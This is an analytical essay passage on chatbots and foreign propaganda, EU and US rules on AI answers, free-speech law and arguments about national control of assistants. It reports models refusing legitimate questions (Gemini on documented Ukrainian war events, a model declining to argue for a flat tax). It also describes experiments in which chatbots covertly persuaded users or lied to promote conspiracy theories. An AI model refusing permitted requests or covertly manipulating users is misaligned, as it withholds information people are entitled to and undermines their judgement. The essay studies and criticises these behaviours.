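Two later audits covered sources beyond the Pravda network. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a test by ISD, which studies extremism and disinformation. Using connections in EU countries, ISD asked four chatbots about five subjects connected with the war, in five languages. Only two of the chatbots' links led to the Pravda network, but 18% of the answers cited a source that ISD attributes to the Russian state. The think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from an EU-sanctioned fake human rights organisation founded by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, leader of the Wagner mercenary group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52% of the answers rejected the claims in some way. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning the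 sanctions.

| Audit | What researchers asked about | What they counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Kremlin-linked claims, most of them obscure | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| ISD, described by Maristany de las Casas | The war, in neutral and loaded questions | Citing any source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
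| Demos, described by Nilsson-Julien | Lurid claims from a sanctioned fake organisation | Repeating the claims or treating them as a legitimate view | 16.6% |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't show a trend. Citing a source is also much less serious than repeating its claims as fact. For example, an answer about peace talks that quotes the Russian foreign ministry on Russia's demands would raise ISD's figure, even though it might be a good answer.

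ISD's breakdown by question type is more informative than its overall figure. Chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a fixed view. Maristany de las Casas classes the last group as malicious and praises Gemini for sometimes declining to answer loaded prompts. But one of the "malicious" questions asks for examples of Ukrainian recruiters seizing men on the street, which Western newspapers have documented. Another asks for a list of war crimes by Ukrainians. Gemini's refusals would look much worse if a Russian assistant had made them about Russian recruiters. A user who is refused an answer to such questions learns less about the war than one who gets United Nations findings alongside a labelled Russian claim.

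The Demos result also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI replied that the model Demos tested had never been part of ChatGPT and that the company had since retired it. Mistral likewise distinguished its raw model from its finished assistant. More recently, in August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested popular chatbots and search engines with 30 questions based on new false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and found that the chatbots did surprisingly well.

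There is a little evidence of actual use. Chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025, according to Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026). This is a gap in the sanctions, but a small one for services with hundreds of millions of users.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms and search engines. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must identify and reduce the "systemic risks" they create. These include the spread of illegal content and "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", which lawful falsehoods can cause. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

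ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot subject to these duties on 31 August 2026 (Schumacher, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, 2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users in the EU (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). It has four months to comply (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, 2026), which puts the deadline around the end of the year.

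The DSA has no category for chatbots, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Lawyers had debated whether it could, since ChatGPT writes its own answers instead of listing pages as a search engine does. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that classification should depend on what the service does for people. The ban on RT is part of a separate sanctions law, but the Commission interprets it as covering search engines, so the designation also weakens any argument that ChatGPT falls outside the ban.

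A search engine can reduce a risk to civic discourse by moving a doubtful page down its ranking, where a determined reader can still find it, but ChatGPT can do so only by changing its answer or refusing to give one. The DSA doesn't define a good answer about an election or a war, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission has supervised ChatGPT for some months.

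Vague duties with large fines can make companies overcautious, as they seem to have done in China. The DSA partly guards against this by including harm to freedom of expression and information in its list of systemic risks, so a chatbot that refused every question about migration would itself create such a risk. Companies must also publish reports on their risk assessments and submit to independent audits, while Chinese companies send their test results only to the regulator. Outsiders will be able to see at least some of the changes OpenAI makes in response to European pressure.

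### Dependence on American models

Some Europeans think the larger danger comes from the United States. *La vassalisation cognitive est une menace existentielle* (2026), an essay by Xavier Olessa-Daragon in the journal Le Grand Continent, argues that Europe is losing control of its own brain by leaving AI to large American companies. It defines a state as cognitively sovereign if it has its own means of producing intelligence and can protect its population from cognitive warfare that would make people less rational.

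Olessa-Daragon calls for Europe to have its own frontier models, data centres and chips, and to train its people to think critically so that they don't depend on AI. Olessa-Daragon also calls for the state to be able to monitor, detect and stop attacks on the population's rationality.

The language resembles Putin's, but it is meant to protect something different. Nikishin, the Russian legal scholar, wants to shield people from attitudes that conflict with traditional values, which amount to a list of approved beliefs. Rationality, by contrast, is a way of forming beliefs, and teaching people to need AI less would strengthen their autonomy against every government, including their own. The demand to stop cognitive attacks is riskier, because an official has to decide which foreign arguments are attacks and might count a forceful American case against European speech laws as one.

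European ownership wouldn't by itself improve a model's answers. In the Demos test, Mistral's model endorsed the story that President Zelensky's circle was draining Ukraine's power grid to mine cryptocurrency. A serious reason to want a European model is that it would protect Europe if a company or president in the United States cut off access or ordered a change in the answers. Keeping out Russian propaganda depends on how developers, wherever they are based, choose and label sources.

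The Commission's plan against foreign interference, the European Democracy Shield of November 2025, mostly avoids dictating content. It proposes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where member states can share warnings about foreign campaigns, and a network of fact-checkers. It also promises support for independent media and for teaching people to judge what they read. Support for journalism would probably help most with data voids, since chatbots can't cite reporting that was never done for lack of money. The plan is a policy paper and creates no new duties for chatbot developers.

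### Is European law itself censorship?

The Trump administration says the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is censorship. In Munich in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told European leaders that their retreat from free speech worried him more than Russia or China. That July, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee argued that the DSA censors Americans too, because platforms tend to apply one set of rules worldwide. In December, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who championed the Act.

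European rules could affect AI users worldwide, depending on how developers comply. If a developer met European demands through post-training, the change would be in the model's weights and would also reach users in Ohio, much as Chinese restrictions reach people who download Chinese models. A filter applied only to European users would avoid this.

The Commission replies that the DSA applies only to services offered in the EU and that other laws, not the DSA, determine which statements are illegal. Its first fine under the Act partly supports this. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers, none of which concerned users' opinions. The reply is weaker on civic discourse, because the DSA's duty concerning it can pressure a company to reduce lawful speech.

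Free-speech critics have a stronger case against the ban on RT and Sputnik. The European Federation of Journalists called it censorship in 2022 and warned that it could backfire. EU governments imposed the ban within days of the invasion of Ukraine, without first consulting a court or an independent media regulator, and it blocks whole outlets, including their accurate reports. Europeans who want to know how the Kremlin addresses foreign audiences now have to rely on secondhand accounts.

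The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive information "without interference by public authority and regardless of frontiers", and requires any limit on it to have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. After the ban was imposed, RT's French branch challenged it on these grounds. The EU's General Court upheld the ban in July 2022, finding it proportionate in view of the war. *EU Sanctions against Disinformation and War Propaganda* analyses another case, brought by internet providers. The ban is still in force. RT was able to argue its case before judges and read their reasons, whereas nothing suggests that a dissident whose name disappears from a Chinese chatbot could do the same.

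These safeguards protect chatbot users less. If a company complies by quietly dropping RT from the pages its chatbot searches, the user sees an ordinary answer and has no reason to go to court. The sanctions do not require the company to tell users about the omission. Meta AI's open refusal is better for users, and a note explaining that EU law bars the chatbot from quoting the outlet would be too.

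The ban is supposed to be temporary. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, when the EU extended it to more outlets in 2023, it declared the measure consistent with the Charter and said it should end once Russia and its media stop conducting propaganda against the Union. The EU itself judges whether they have stopped, and the ban is now in its fifth year.

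## United States rules on "ideological neutrality" in AI

The US government, some of whose officials call European rules censorship, has its own conditions for AI answers. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The order doesn't cover models sold to the public, and Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how those work.

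### The two principles

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The other principle, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its replies in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user has asked for them or can readily find out about them.

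A defender of epistemic autonomy could accept nearly all of this. The rule on hidden judgements is stricter than OpenAI's Model Spec, which lets a business give a model a one-sided viewpoint and keep the instruction confidential.

Trump gave three examples of what he wanted to stop, without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. This was evidently Google's Gemini, which drew such pictures in February 2024. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races. The third example was an answer that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first is a factual error and the second is unequal treatment, so both fail almost any standard of balance. The third is a silly moral judgement, but the opposite answer would be a moral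 judgement too.

The order's description of DEI is more problematic. It covers the suppression of facts about race or sex, which the truth-seeking principle already rules out, but also the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Social scientists use and debate these concepts, and a model can hardly explain the debate without mentioning them. DEI is also the only dogma the order names. The general wording would let an official look for nationalist or religious dogma too, but the order gives no examples of either.

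The ban on encoding judgements covers only what developers do intentionally, so a slant that a model picks up from state media in its training text would not break this part of the rule.

A vendor can also meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the ideological judgements built into its model. Trump instructed the budget office to accept the model's system prompt, specifications or test results as sufficient disclosure, and to avoid demanding the weights. A company could therefore sell an agency a model with an openly progressive or conservative system prompt. Disclosure wouldn't excuse false answers, because the allowance applies only to the neutrality principle.

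### What vendors must hand over

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending, turned the principles into instructions on 11 December 2025. In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing contracts before extending them. The memo repeats the neutrality principle almost word for word but drops the phrase "such as DEI".

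Every vendor has to supply four things:

- the developer's policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, usually covering training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Most large developers publish the first three anyway. An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the model, can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of political bias tests. It can also ask whether a reseller has modified the model and about any change the company made to comply with another government's regulations.

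Under that last item, a vendor that had post-trained its model to satisfy Chinese assessors or the European Commission would have to say so if an agency asked. None of the other governments discussed so far requires this disclosure. But the vendor gives its answer to the agency, and a citizen who uses a chatbot on a federal website may never see it.

Vought's memo does not define a neutral answer or set a pass mark, whereas the Chinese standard sets percentages. Agencies judge compliance mainly from the vendor's own documents, and Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Vendors can be careless or dishonest when they evaluate themselves, but self-evaluation has the advantage of giving officials less room to impose their own idea of neutrality.

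The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also doesn't require agencies to apply the principles to free open-source models. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The memo expires after two years unless the director extends it.

### From principles to contract clauses

The wording changed as agencies drafted their contracts. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, released a strict draft titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It restored the reference to DEI and left out the exception for judgements that users request or can see. Read literally, the draft would have forbidden a vendor to build in a viewpoint even if the vendor disclosed it to everyone.

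GSA also reserved the right to test models with its own benchmarks and to keep the questions secret. Secrecy makes it harder for vendors to train for the test, but a company could also lose business over its model's answer to a question without being able to see the answer or challenge the question. The Russian draft rules, despite their faults, provide for publishing the test tasks.

In May the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) gave the department's contracting officers a finished clause. The clause is more even-handed than the order because it protects every "political party, ideology, or viewpoint" without naming any. Vendors must test for bias with methods that include paired prompts, which Anthropic used in its own test, and must correct at their own expense any systematic bias the government finds. The clause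 does not yet apply to the companies that run the department's laboratories.

Contractors objected that they could not promise neutrality for models they only resell. In August an industry coalition told GSA that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA conceded much of this in the policy it released at the end of September, which was mandatory from 19 October (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The policy dropped the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments", and vendors now have to make only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

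| Document | What it asks of the model | Exception for open or requested viewpoints | What a vendor risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of dogmas "such as DEI"; no intentional partisan judgements | Yes | Termination, and the cost of removing the model |
| Vought's memo, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI | Yes | Termination if it refuses to correct a violation |
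| GSA's draft, March 2026 | As in the order, including DEI | No | Suspension until it fixes the problem; removal costs after termination |
| Department of Energy's clause, May 2026 | No default preference for or against any party, ideology or viewpoint | Only if the user explicitly asks | Withheld payment, suspension, a bad performance record, termination |
| GSA's clause, September 2026, as Will reported it | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity | Not needed, since the ban has gone | Suspension at any time; removal costs up to 25% of the order's value |

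In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and made them a primary criterion for buying AI. One critic quoted in R Street's *Tech leader* called the deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. On 20 October the department sent its buyers templates for applying Trump's principles. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), compliance is mandatory but each branch may adapt the wording. A company that sells the same model to the Pentagon and the Department of Energy may therefore have to satisfy two definitions of neutrality.

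### Pressure beyond purchasing

Trump's administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of some ninety recommendations, on the day he signed the order. One is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. Companies follow this guidance voluntarily, so the deletions would not force them to change their models. But a developer that checks its model for false claims about vaccines or elections would lose some official support for doing so.

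The plan also recommends that the Commerce Department test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, which led to CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Kimi. It does not propose testing whether American models repeat the American government's talking points, which users in the United States are at least as likely to encounter.

Trump went further in December 2025 with an order against state AI laws. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it created a task force to challenge such laws in court, ordered a review to identify those that require ideological bias or changes to truthful outputs, and restricted some federal funds for states that keep them. Trump's example was Colorado's AI Act, and he argued that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results. Colorado has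 since revised the act, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

A state law that made chatbots hide facts would deserve this treatment. Colorado's law was a poor example because it mainly dealt with AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A lender that stops using postcodes because they track race may make slightly worse predictions, but that doesn't cause a chatbot to give anyone a false answer about history.

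The same order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when such state laws conflict with the federal ban on deceiving customers. The FTC's proposal, published on 1 July 2026, applies to companies' dealings with the public. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* called the proposal a "fairly aggressive theory" of regulating models. A year earlier, Trump had written that the government should be hesitant to regulate the private market.

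The FTC's proposed policy assumes that people expect a chatbot to aim at truth and at the goals they set for it. A company is therefore likely to deceive them if, without adequate warning, it steers the chatbot's answers towards "unexpected objectives", which include ideological agendas (quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*). Companies can reduce their risk with a clear notice, but not one in the fine print, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*.

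This would do more for users than anything in the purchasing rules if it were applied impartially. It would seem to cover DeepSeek's app when it omits the 1989 Tiananmen killings, and a business that secretly instructs ChatGPT to argue its case. It might even have covered xAI when Grok looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering, although xAI could reply that it never intended this. The remedy is also right, because a company may keep its viewpoint as long as it discloses it.

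The FTC's role raises doubts because it would have to decide which answers are truthful and which objectives are ideological, and it took up the task on instructions from a president with strong opinions on both. The privacy group EPIC (2026) also objected that the commission has no power to override state laws, and that complying with a consumer protection law is not deceptive.

State officials can also put pressure on AI companies. In July 2025, two weeks before Trump's first order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Someone had asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Some had put Trump last, though Microsoft's had apparently declined to give a ranking. Bailey called the rankings that put Trump last factually wrong, citing his support for Israel, and suggested they might be consumer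 fraud. He demanded internal records on how the companies select or suppress material.

A bare ranking of presidents is a bad answer because it presents a judgement as a measurement. A better answer would explain the possible criteria and what each president's defenders and critics point to. But Bailey was complaining about Trump's place in the list. His letters treated an unwelcome judgement about a leader as a breach of law, as the Indian minister did when he responded to Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi.

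### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government much less when it buys a product than when it regulates one. An agency buying an assistant for its staff may specify a neutral tone, just as it may specify the contents of a training manual, but a law requiring every chatbot in the country to adopt that tone would be much harder to defend in court.

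The government's freedom as a buyer has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make groups adopt a policy against prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS, because the condition applied beyond the programme it was funding. By analogy, an agency may set terms for the model it buys but probably not for the company's other products. The two are harder to separate with AI than with manuals, because Trump's order covers how developers build a model, and changing the weights of a model sold to everyone affects every user. A separate system prompt for government customers would avoid the problem. GSA's March draft is consistent with this approach, since it provided for testing the system as configured for government users.

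The government also may not use its contracts to punish a company for speaking. The leading recent case on AI concerned a different dispute, over the military's use of Anthropic's models. The Pentagon demanded a contract term allowing "all lawful uses", Anthropic refused, and in early 2026 the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".

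Two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In March Judge Rita Lin found classic illegal retaliation, relying partly on an internal memo that complained of Anthropic's hostility "through the press", as Defense One (2026) reported. Her order still let the government stop using Anthropic's products by lawful means, according to Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a separate challenge. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused the contract term. The judges noted that Anthropic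 had argued for limits on AI for years without losing business.

That ruling may not last. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. If the reasoning survives, a vendor that lost a contract because its model failed a neutrality test would have a weak constitutional claim. The claim would be stronger if the vendor could show that officials had used the test as a pretext for punishing its executives' opinions.

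Officials can also violate the First Amendment through informal threats, without passing a rule. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator had pressed companies to drop it because of its support for gun ownership, and had hinted that she would overlook their other violations if they did. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise a view and try to persuade companies, but they may not threaten companies to suppress it. Bailey's letters come close to an unlawful threat, since he had the power to sue, complained about a particular opinion and raised the prospect of legal consequences. He could answer that asking for records is an ordinary step in a consumer investigation.

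These protections would be strongest if a model's answers counted as the developer's speech, which courts have not settled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to display as expression when it applies the platform's own standards, but left open the case of algorithms that only respond to users' behaviour. A developer that trains a model on a published constitution seems similar to a platform applying its own standards, but nobody at the company chose or read the particular sentence that a user receives. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to hold that a companion chatbot's output was speech.

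If an AI model's output isn't speech, a state could try to regulate an answer about a president as it regulates car brakes. Users might still have a claim of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The decision rested on the recipients' right to read the material. That right is much closer to epistemic autonomy than a company's right to speak is, and it would not depend on whether a machine can be a speaker.

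### Two readings of neutrality

Supporters can read Trump's order as protecting users from hidden bias, since it calls for truthful answers, allows any viewpoint the user requests, and treats disclosure as a remedy for bias. Critics read it as letting the government define neutrality. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who fears that "ideological" could become a code word for content that officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that even the milder GSA clause leaves the government room to coerce vendors, though less than the drafts did.

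Suppose a federal employee asks why white families in the United States have more wealth on average than black families. A balanced answer would cover inheritance, past discrimination in housing and lending, and differences in income, education and family structure. It would say that scholars disagree about how much each matters, and that some describe the lasting effects of discrimination as systemic racism.

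On the protective reading, this answer passes easily. On the other reading, an assessor could mark it as "unsolicited ideological content", because the employee never mentioned systemic racism and the order lists that concept under DEI. A cautious vendor would then train the model to drop the term, and perhaps the explanation with it, so the employee would get a slanted answer from a model certified as neutral. The order does not require this result, since describing a view is different from manipulating an answer in its favour, but its list of concepts makes the mistake easy to make.

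The order should be simpler to apply to settled facts. Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election, though Trump has never accepted the result. The truth-seeking principle requires the model to say that Biden won, and the order makes no exception for facts that embarrass the president. A good answer can add that Trump disputes the result and that courts rejected his side's challenges.

The Department of Energy's clause requires that default answers not "disadvantage" any party or viewpoint, but a true statement can do that. The clause also requires factual accuracy and doesn't specify which duty prevails. GSA's September clause protects facts better because it avoids this conflict, requiring accuracy and leaving parties and viewpoints out of the vendor's duties. The best version would combine GSA's clause with the order's rule that users must be able to find out about any built-in viewpoint.

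The text of the order supports the protective reading better than its title suggests. The worry is the government's discretion in applying it, which includes secret benchmarks, undefined terms and the power to suspend a model at any time. A vendor that wants to keep a large customer may stop its model from making a disputed statement long before anyone cancels a contract. But the purchasing rules leave Americans free to use other assistants, and a company that objects can turn down the contract and keep selling to everyone else. Chinese developers cannot reject their government's rules and still offer a chatbot to the public in China.

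### Whether the order changed any model

The developers' own bias tests cannot show whether the order changed their models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less biased than its predecessors, but it released GPT-5 only two weeks after Trump signed the order and must have done most of the training before then. OpenAI's rule on objectivity also dates from before the order, in 2024. The timing is consistent with the order having encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their tests that autumn, whether or not it changed their models.

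A proper study would ask the same political questions of versions trained before and after the order, and separate the order's influence from changes the developers had already planned. It would also need access to the versions that agencies use, because a vendor could satisfy a contract with a special system prompt and leave its public assistant unchanged. According to Will, GSA's clause requires contractors to report within seven days any material change that makes a model's output more biased. Those reports go to the government, so the public may not learn of them.

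## Arguments for and against national control over an assistant's answers

A critic can easily dismiss what officials in Moscow or Beijing say about foreign chatbots as self-serving. But there is a better argument for national control, and a small democracy with no wish to silence anyone could make it too:

1. No assistant is free of values, because whoever trains it decides what it learns and how it answers.
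2. In most countries, a few foreign firms make those decisions and so set the defaults.
3. The defaults shape what people believe, and they do so at scale.
4. A people may govern what shapes its common life, as it governs its schools.

Therefore a people may use its state to govern how assistants answer within its borders.

The state appears only in the conclusion, not in the premises. The premises also don't include the claim that governing an assistant has to mean governing its answers.

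### The values in every model

There is good evidence that models carry values. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the model that wrote it, in a new conversation, and asked it to rate how the writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive. This is closer to ordinary use than a political questionnaire, since someone who types "Tell me about Edward Snowden" hasn't asked for an opinion of him.

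Chinese models answering in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models did when answering in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty.

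Buyl and colleagues didn't identify the cause, and the models they tested date from 2024. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training and finds that the prompt's language amplifies it. The experiments with Chinese state media showed that training text can also matter. Developers make choices at both stages, so the premise is true.

Every assistant may be slanted to some degree, but that doesn't show that a government's slant is no worse than a developer's. This would follow if all assistants were equally slanted, but the study found only that models differ. A model that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese weapons scientist leaves the user with no idea who he was, which is worse than describing him a little too warmly, even though neither description is perfectly neutral.

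Buyl and colleagues decline to say which models are more neutral, because they regard neutrality itself as a cultural and ideological idea. They conclude that laws enforcing neutrality are open to political abuse, and they prefer transparency and a variety of competing models. They also think their findings may lead governments to support domestic models, especially for languages with little available text.

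### Foreign defaults

Most countries depend on a few AI suppliers. Brookings lists the wish for models that reflect local language, law and norms among the main reasons governments give for pursuing AI sovereignty. But the argument from dependence is weak where control is tightest. China's rules apply mostly to Chinese companies, and Russia has its own assistants, Alice and GigaChat, so dependence on foreign suppliers can't justify dictating what those countries' assistants say.

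The worry is reasonable for other countries. A supplier gains influence by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every party can use those models. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes tests in which researchers asked GPT-5.6-terra to argue for various British policies. In 5 of 10 runs, it refused to argue for a flat tax that might cost lower earners more. A British party that favoured such a tax could fairly object, whether or not anyone at OpenAI had intended the refusal.

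That party could at least try another company's model. If the British government ordered every assistant to treat flat taxes the same way, switching models would not help. Dependence on a few foreign firms is therefore a reason to want more suppliers, and uniform control of answers would remove much of the benefit of having them.

### How much assistants change minds

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people and AI models try to change participants' opinions on British policies. The text conversations lasted about 14 minutes. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a non-political chat did. The AI models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

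The models seem to have won by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length. Under those limits, they did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

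This would alarm anyone who distrusts foreign assistants, but the researchers had told the models to persuade. The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom they contacted again five to ten months later.

Putin warned of a model that passes on its values imperceptibly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to testing that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 participants. For eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer measure of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect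 of the covert arguments.

A defender of national control can answer that 1% of 40 million voters is 400,000 people, enough to decide a close referendum. But the chatbot argued against whatever each participant already believed, whereas many voters would already agree with an assistant slanted in one direction. Voters would also be hearing from parties, relatives and the news.

A more serious gap in the evidence is that the participants already had a view, and the chatbot argued against it. A student who first learns about 1989 from a chatbot has no earlier view to defend, and may never discover that the chatbot left out the killings. The study covered eight weeks of remarks about economic policy, so it can't show how much that matters.

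Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, a covert campaign is objectionable even if it has little effect, and an openly persuasive conversation can be legitimate if its claims are honest, however large its effect.

The claim that defaults shape belief at scale is plausible for some subjects, but much weaker than the official warnings suggest. The slant of state-run assistants may likewise change fewer opinions than critics fear. That doesn't answer the users' complaint, because they have lost information they asked for even if their opinions stay the same.

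### Scanlon's argument about false beliefs

Even if later assistants do change minds on a large scale, it wouldn't follow that a state may control their answers. In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that certain harms can never help to justify a restriction on speech. A course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare lists these as the harm people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs and the harm they go on to do because the speech convinced them it was worth doing.

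Scanlon argued that citizens are responsible for their own beliefs, and that a state denies this when it shields them from bad arguments. His principle still allows many restrictions. For example, the state may suppress a recipe for nerve gas, because it gives people the means to kill and not merely a reason. An assistant may therefore have to refuse to give weapons instructions, but not arguments for leaving or joining NATO.

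The right to receive information can cover a machine's answers because it belongs to the audience, like the right to read foreign propaganda in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* gives the example of a ban on Marx's *Capital*, where the strongest complaint comes from living readers who wanted to judge the book for themselves, since Marx is dead.

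In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) calls his earlier appeal to autonomy a mistake. People use the word for a capacity that information improves, for a liberty, and for responsibility for one's beliefs, and these can conflict. His principle was also too broad, because it would have ruled out laws against false advertising, even though such laws may well leave people in a better position to decide.

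This concession helps a government that wants to stop assistants from deceiving users, because a ban on hidden manipulation, like the one in the EU's AI Act, can protect people's ability to judge. It doesn't help a government that wants to correct users' political views, because Scanlon keeps the old rule for political speech and defends it on different grounds. People have an important interest in making up their own minds about political questions, and a government with the power to suppress political speech as false would threaten that interest. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2026) still draws on Scanlon's earlier argument to defend broad tolerance of expression, while noting that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

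### Protecting people from error

Some philosophers defend epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with people's inquiries without consulting them, so that they end up with truer beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who introduced the term in 1991, gave the example of judges who keep prejudicial evidence from a jury, which few people object to. Few philosophers now think that truth reliably wins an open debate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites much evidence that human reasoning is seriously limited.

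AI's ability to promote conspiracy theories strengthens the case for national control. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models were allowed to lie, and they could raise belief as well as lower it. Participants who heard arguments for the conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI than those who heard arguments against it.

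Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. Most users would probably welcome this kind of paternalism. It is also far from national control, since it requires accuracy about every subject, including the government.

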